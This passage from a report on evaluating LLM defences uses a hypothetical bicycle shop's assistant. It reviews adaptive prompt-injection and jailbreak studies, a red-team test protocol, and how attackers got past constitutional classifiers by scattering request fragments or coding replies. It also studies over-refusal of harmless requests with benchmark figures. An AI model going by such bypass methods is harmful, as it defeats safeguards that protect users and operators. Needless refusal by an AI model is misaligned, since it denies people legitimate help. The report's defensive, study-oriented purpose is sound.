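A developer might argue that few attackers run an automated search, so a defence that stops the rest is worth having. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors limited but useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks. In their tests, a trained detector called PIGuard cut the fixed attack's ASR on Gemini from 30% to 0%, while the two prompt-based injection defences cut it only to 28% and 21%.

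The evidence for safety examples comes mainly from static tests. On Vicuna, ICD stopped most of the suffixes borrowed from other models and most attacks that used a single harmful example. Someone might copy such attacks from a website and try them once. But Vicuna is an old and weakly protected model, and current models may already refuse most copied attacks without safety examples.

The human competition is a better guide to casual attackers, since its participants ranged from experts to beginners and didn't know whether a defence was present. It tested each defence in one scenario, with and without the defence, on six models. With Spotlighting, the success rate (the share of submissions that succeeded) rose on four of the six models, including from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Prompt sandwiching also had mixed results. Some of these differences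 may reflect who attempted which challenge, but they don't suggest that either defence reliably stops ordinary people.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) concludes that lightweight defences on small open models stop straightforward attacks but not long prompts that lead the model through a chain of reasoning. With a strengthened system prompt, two of the models had attack success rates near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B's was still about 39%. However, the defended models faced harder attacks than the undefended ones, so comparing their results can't show how much the defences helped.

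### Other adaptive tests

Other studies have found large gaps between static and adaptive results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed all eight injection defences they tested, with ASRs above 50%. It attributes such results to the attacker's access to the model's gradients or the detector's decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the competition's participants had neither kind of access and still beat every challenge.

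*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across the defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Static attacks rarely succeeded against MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50.0% of the time.

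These adaptive ASRs are well below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues often reached, probably in part because the attacks were weaker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack succeeded in two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while the paper's own attack succeeded in six within 25 queries. A developer who reports a low adaptive ASR may therefore only have tried a weak attack. Comparison with earlier adaptive attacks is difficult, according to the paper, because few have reproducible implementations.

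The same study is the only one of these to test a flagship model from autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in the test, but when the attacker was another copy of it, raising the attacker's budget from 150 queries to the maximum was enough to increase the ASR from 13% to 34%.

The most relevant test for the bicycle shop is probably *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations to try to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret, the first two within ten rounds. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before release and let no secrets through in 15,000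 attacks. The shop could protect its discount code this way, but not answers without fixed wording.

No adaptive test of ICD or SCR on current flagship models has turned up.

### What repeated attempts do to a low ASR

Attackers who get a refusal can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

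1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Half of all attackers would succeed within 35 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A defence that blocks every attack in a static test may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If none of 600 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/600, or 0.5%, the upper end of a 95% interval. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

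Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. A 2% average may come from half the requests having a 4% chance per attempt and the other half having none. A hundred attempts would then succeed for only 49% of requests. If the model's settings remove all randomness, sending the same message again achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of their 800 attempts. The researchers suspect that several parallel searches would have worked better than one long one.

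### A test protocol

A developer can run an adaptive test on a copy of the product, replacing anything secret with harmless stand-ins. The bicycle shop could use a fake discount code and invented customer records.

1. Decide what the attacker knows. In security research, the usual assumption is that the attacker knows the design, and the shop should run at least one test in which the attacker has the full text of the safety examples. If attackers can get secrets out of current models, they can probably get the examples out too. A second test can give the attacker only the assistant's replies. For prompt injection, the shop also has to decide whether the attacker sees what the agent does. Competition participants could watch its actions live, but somebody who plants text in a supplier's email usually can't, unless he can practise on the same product first.

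2. Set a query budget and record the ASR at several points along the way. A single figure at the end hides whether a typical success took five attempts or 500.

3. Keep some types of attack out of the design. If the staff wrote the examples in response to fake staff forms, the test needs attacks that have nothing to do with forms. Otherwise it shows only that the examples work on the attacks that inspired them.

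4. Attack the same model without the safety examples, using the same budget. GPT-5 Mini had a static ASR of 0% with no defence at all, so any defence added to it would have looked perfect. The undefended version needs its own search, since the best attack on one version may not be the best on the other.

5. Repeat the search from several starting points and use more than one kind of attack. Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model that writes the prompts for one attack, and its ASR on Qwen3-8B varied from 27% to 61%. If an attacker could try all four helpers, it would be 88%. Averages over different attacks can mislead in a similar way. GPT-5.2's average ASR over 16 attacks was 4.7%, but the strongest one reached 41.8%. The shop should report the strongest.

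6. Let people try. In the 29 scenarios that both people and automated search attempted, the search broke 69% and the participants, taken together, broke all of them. The best single participant who tried every scenario broke 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people. The shop's staff could spend an afternoon on it, with a description of the defence in front of them.

7. Read every apparent success, and a sample of the failures. A search keeps whatever the automated judge scores highly, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe replies harmful, and its errors are independent, a search of 100 attempts will appear to succeed 63% of the time against a perfectly safe model. The judge's instructions matter too. Hong and colleagues gave one judge the same saved replies twice. It called 83% to 94% of them harmful when it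 saw the attack prompt, and 3% to 18% when it saw the original request.

Tests should count blank replies and timeouts separately. In Jaiswal and colleagues' jailbreak test, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 49 of 73 prompts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 67%. But 20 prompts timed out, and among the 53 that finished, the ASR was 92%. Qwen3-4B gave no harmful answers because it didn't complete any replies.

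Suppose the shop picks 50 things that the assistant must not reveal or do, and gets these invented results:

| Forbidden results obtained, out of 50 | Static test, one attempt | Adaptive, within 10 attempts | Within 50 | Within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety examples | 14 | 29 | 42 | 47 |
| With safety examples | 2 | 11 | 31 | 45 |

On the static test, the examples cut the ASR from 28% to 4%, but after 200 adaptive attempts the two versions are almost equally vulnerable. The examples still slow the attacker down, and how much this helps depends on the shop's other safeguards. If the shop can suspend an account after ten suspicious messages, the examples reduce the attacker's chance of success from 58% to 22%. If the attacker can open a new account each time, the last column is a better guide, and the examples add very little protection.

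If the shop rewrites its examples in response, it has to run the search again, because the attacks it found the first time are now a static list that wasn't adapted to the new examples.

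## Counting false refusals and costs, and comparing other safeguards

A model that refuses every message has an attack success rate of zero, so a developer also has to measure how a defence affects ordinary users. Useful measures are refusals of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, mistakes on ordinary tasks, added delay and added tokens.

Tests on ordinary tasks reveal little about false refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* tested two prompt defences on diffusion language models, the self-reminder and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO). With either defence, the models refused on average less than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and programming. They refused far more of the harmless requests in XSTest. The undefended models refused 12.2% of these requests. The self-reminder raised that rate by 8.3 percentage points, and RPO raised it by 16.1 points, to more than a quarter.

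Wei and colleagues, who first tested In-Context Defense (ICD), claim that it doesn't share other defences' tendency to reject harmless prompts, but they checked this only on language-understanding tasks (GLUE) and general conversation (MT-Bench). With two safety examples, GPT-4's GLUE score rose from 88.1 to 89.4 and Vicuna's fell from 70.3 to 69.8, so ordinary quality held up. These tests don't show how the models treat borderline requests, and Varshney and colleagues found that one refusal example could make Llama-2 refuse 38% of safe prompts.

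Chen and colleagues' evaluation is a better template. They tested their single refusal example on XSTest, OKTest, five sets of general tasks and two sets of long documents.

### XSTest and its successors

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word that also has a harmless meaning, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process". Others ask about violence in a video game, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private details. The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that answers everything does perfectly on the safe prompts but fails on the unsafe ones.

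Two people labelled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might call killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggest some ways to do it. These are the results on the safe prompts for models that have all since been superseded:

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
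| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

The system prompts contained no examples, yet they changed the rate of full refusals by 9 to 24 percentage points. Röttger and colleagues attribute false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. For example, Llama-2 treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs. Llama-2's developers dropped its system prompt after similar criticism.

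Current models have nearly solved XSTest, so a defence also needs a harder test. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models write harmless requests that look harmful, across 44 categories. They kept a request only if at least one model in a pool refused it, and people then checked the roughly 1,100 test prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 such prompts. Its hard subset contains those that at least three of the largest or newest models of the time rejected.

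Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran all three tests in August 2026, shortly before the flagship models of autumn 2026 appeared. Two judge models from other companies had to agree before a reply counted as a refusal. The table gives four of the six models, with HarmBench for comparison:

| Test | Opus 5, stopped by provider's classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused by model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by model | Haiku 4.5, refused by model |
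|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 91.6% | 98.4% |

Both of the harder tests use prompts chosen because earlier models refused them, so the high refusal rates don't mean that these models turn away a quarter of their real users. The tests are useful for comparing models, or the same model with and without a defence, but only a product's own traffic can show how many customers a defence affects.

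Opus 5's results also show that editing the prompt can't fix every false refusal. Across all of Jordan's tests, the provider's classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 requests, including 517 that the tests label harmless. The model itself refused 790. Changing the safety examples might affect the model's refusals but not the classifier's blocks, so a developer should log the two separately.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how the developer counts refusals. A search for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. The search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because they sounded conversational. Repeating each request helps show whether a model refuses consistently. When Jordan resubmitted harmless prompts that a model had refused, the same model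 answered some of the repeats and refused others for up to 15% of the prompts.

A yes-or-no count can hide useful partial answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of harmless requests that get at least some safe help:

(full compliance + safe partial compliance) / all harmless requests.

DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, complied with 87.5% of FalseReject's requests on the ordinary count but gave at least some safe help on 99.7%.

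The bicycle shop can write its own small version of XSTest. A customer might ask how to kill a squeak in the brakes, how to break a chain to replace a link, or whether a relative's staff discount covers repairs. A customer who has lost the key to her own lock is a harder case, and the shop should decide on the right answer before testing. Each request needs a close counterpart that the assistant should refuse.

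### Using examples to reduce refusals

Ray and Bhalani (2024), in *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models*, used prompting to make models less cautious. They ran XSTest's 250 safe prompts on four models, all since superseded. According to the abstract, the models misclassified 26.1% of these prompts as dangerous and refused them. The results section gives 25.3% (253 refusals in 1,000), which matches the counts for the individual models.

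They then tried few-shot examples, added context such as a note that a scene is fictional, and follow-up requests for a more helpful answer. The table compares the original refusals with those left after the most successful strategy for each model:

| Model | Refused at first, of 250 | Still refused | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 149 | 14 | Few-shot examples |
| Gemma 7B | 44 | 2 | Follow-up requests |
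| Phi-3 Mini | 33 | 1 | Few-shot examples, narrowly |
| Command R+ | 27 | 1 | Added context |

The examples removed about 90% of Llama-2's false refusals. The overall fall, from 25.3% to 1.8%, came from all three strategies combined.

Several features of the study make the prompting look more effective than it is. Llama-2's 149 refusals equal the sum of the full and partial refusals that Röttger and colleagues reported for it, so more than a third of them were replies that mixed refusing with answering. Ray and Bhalani also had to write separate examples for each category of prompt, and a fixed set in a product would probably help less. One of the printed "few-shot" prompts is closer to an argument than to a set of examples. In it, the user insists that a scene is for a film and passes on a friend's suggestions before asking again.

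More seriously, the prompting also led the models to answer some unsafe requests, including violent ones. Ray and Bhalani give examples but no rate, so readers cannot tell whether the models became better at recognising harmless requests or less cautious about everything.

Together, the study and Varshney and colleagues' results show that a model tends to refuse more after seeing examples of refusals, and to answer more after seeing answers to alarming but harmless questions. Either kind of example can shift responses to legitimate and harmful requests in the same direction. Varshney and colleagues' mixed examples avoided most of this problem, but a developer still has to run both the safe and unsafe prompts in a test like XSTest after every change.

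Other prompt changes can reduce false refusals too. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) identified the words that triggered refusals, then either told the model to ignore those words or rephrased the request. They report that compliance with safe prompts rose substantially on four Llama models while protection against unsafe ones held up. Adding reassuring context, however, can increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models became more likely to refuse when a prompt invoked legal authority, and cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. If the shop builds a tool for its own staff, telling the model that the user is authorised might make it less helpful.

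### Time and tokens

Fixed examples are among the safeguards that add the least running time. Wei and colleagues report that one safety example raised Vicuna's inference time by 1% and two raised it by 2%, while GPT-4's rose by less than 1%. A second full run of the model, as when comparing two prompts, roughly doubles the computation. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) increases running time by about two thirds.

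ICD adds so little time because a model can read its input in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time. The cost may rise by a larger percentage than the response time. Suppose a request has 400 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. The request costs 400 + 5 × 200 = 1,400 units. Adding four examples totalling 200 tokens raises that to 1,600, or by 14%. Running the original prompt twice costs 2,800. Some providers charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, so with them a fixed list of examples costs less than one that changes each time.

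Average delay can mislead when a safeguard acts on only some messages. The shop should also record the delay for the slowest 5% of replies, because these include the messages that go to a second check. A filter that waits for the whole reply also prevents the application from showing text as the model writes it.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are manipulated. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the manipulated requests and 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are correct is

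900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%.

More generally, if a share π of requests is manipulated, the true positive rate is *t* and the false positive rate is *f*, then

share of correct flags = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

To make half the flags correct in this example, the developer would have to lower the false positive rate to about 0.09% without losing any true positives. A test on 400 ordinary requests can't establish a rate that low, because even zero false positives would be compatible with a rate of about 0.7%.

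Blocking every flagged request stops 900 attacks and turns away 9,990 legitimate requests, so it is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about eleven times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. Helping someone make a weapon easily meets that threshold. Leaking a discount code might not, since the shop can replace the code but may not win back a customer whom the assistant treated as a fraudster.

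Answering a clarifying question takes an ordinary customer a few seconds. The assistant could ask which order the customer means, or request a login before discussing it. This works best when the application can check the answer. If an attacker only needs a more convincing story, the clarifying question gives him another attempt, and repeated attempts defeated most defences in adaptive tests.

Human review avoids refusing requests automatically, but at two minutes per flag, 10,890 flags would take 363 hours. If a second detector screened the flagged requests first, catching 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 5% of the ordinary requests, the queue would shrink to 855 attacks and about 500 ordinary requests. Then 63% of the flags would be correct, and review would take about 45 hours. However, the second detector would miss 45 attacks, in addition to the 100 that the first one missed.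 This calculation assumes that the second detector doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so the two should differ in more than the wording of their prompts.

### Refusal training

An operator with access to a model's weights can train it to refuse harmful requests instead of putting safety instructions or examples in every prompt. Training adds no tokens to later requests, and its effect remains if somebody removes the system prompt. But it is much slower to change than a list of examples, and it can cause the same false refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how strengthening a model's refusals of harmful prompts can also make it reject harmless ones that share their vocabulary.

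The remedy resembles the one for prompts. Zhang and colleagues provide about 15,000 training requests that look harmful but aren't, with replies that distinguish safe readings from unsafe ones and answer the safe reading. They report that training on these examples substantially reduced needless refusals without weakening safety or general ability.

If attackers have the weights as well, they can run the model without the developer's prompt or any external filter. The only remaining safeguard is the model's safety training, which they can undo with further training.

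### Trained input and output classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes two classifiers, separate from the model they guard. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of which content to allow and which to block, and added a large pool of harmless messages and replies to limit false alarms. The original system refused 0.38% of production traffic and needed 23% more computation.

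Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past this design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through harmless text, or have the model reply in coded language that looked innocent without the question. The researchers therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the preceding conversation. They then reduced computation by running it only on suspicious exchanges.

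The final system first uses a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that the model has already produced. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, and the system combines their scores. The system flags about 500 exchanges in a million.

People paid to find jailbreaks then attacked four versions with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious weakness in the table is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

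| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computation. If the older system in the table added about 23% to the model's computation, as the original did, the final system would add less than 1%, in the same range as ICD.

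The other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, and two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, but chance alone would give one or none roughly 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked across the questions on the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

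Even so, the evidence for these classifiers is far stronger than for any set of safety examples. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack by people who could adapt to it, while ICD's adaptive test used automated searches of 100 steps on small models. But the classifiers cover a narrow set of subjects that Anthropic defined in advance, and they wouldn't recognise the bicycle shop's discount code as a secret. An operator who reaches a model only through a provider's service also can't build the probe, because it needs the model's internal activations.

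### Limits on what an agent may do

Permission limits don't depend on recognising an attack. The shop can let its agent read only the logged-in customer's orders, send email only to addresses already on file, and issue refunds only up to a fixed amount without staff approval. Ordinary application code enforces these rules. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send the customer list to an outsider, the email program rejects the address.

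The same principle applies to secrets such as the discount code. The shop can deny the assistant access to them and filter them out of its replies.

Even with limits on tools, an attacker may be able to obtain many small refunds that each fall below the threshold, and the model can still write a harmful reply. Limits also create extra work for users, which the shop should count alongside false refusals. For example, somebody has to approve the address every time the owner wants to write to a new supplier.

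### Where developers use examples

OpenAI's 2025 guide to its gpt-oss-safeguard models recommends putting labelled examples in the detector's prompt, not the answering model's. The company's Model Spec permits invented assistant messages but doesn't recommend them as a defence against attacks.

For severe misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on trained classifiers rather than a few examples in the answering model's prompt. Anthropic's published defence against requests for weapons is the system described above. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a similar system, in which a fast classifier first decides whether content concerns biology and a more compute-intensive check follows only when needed.

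However, a developer can change examples within hours, while adjusting a trained classifier can take days. The table therefore includes the time available to stop a new attack, along with the severity of the harm and access to the model's weights. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no published experiment compares all these options on one product.

| Harm if an attack succeeds | Operator has the weights? | Time available to stop a new attack | Main safeguard | Role of safety examples |
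|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible, such as a leaked discount code | No | Hours | Keep secrets out of the assistant's reach and filter replies in code | A few mixed examples, if tests show a gain |
| Small and reversible | Yes | Weeks | Training on both refused and answered borderline requests | Temporary fix until the next training run |
| Serious but limited, such as exposed customer records or false payments | No | Hours | Permission limits and staff approval | In a detector that sends suspicious requests for review |
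| Serious but limited | Yes | Days | Permission limits and a trained detector | Temporary fix while the detector learns the new attack |
| Severe, such as practical help with a weapon | No | Hours | A provider with trained classifiers, and a way to switch the feature off | Not to be relied on |
| Severe | Yes | Hours | Trained classifiers that read the whole exchange, continued outside testing, and a way to switch the feature off | At most a minor extra layer |
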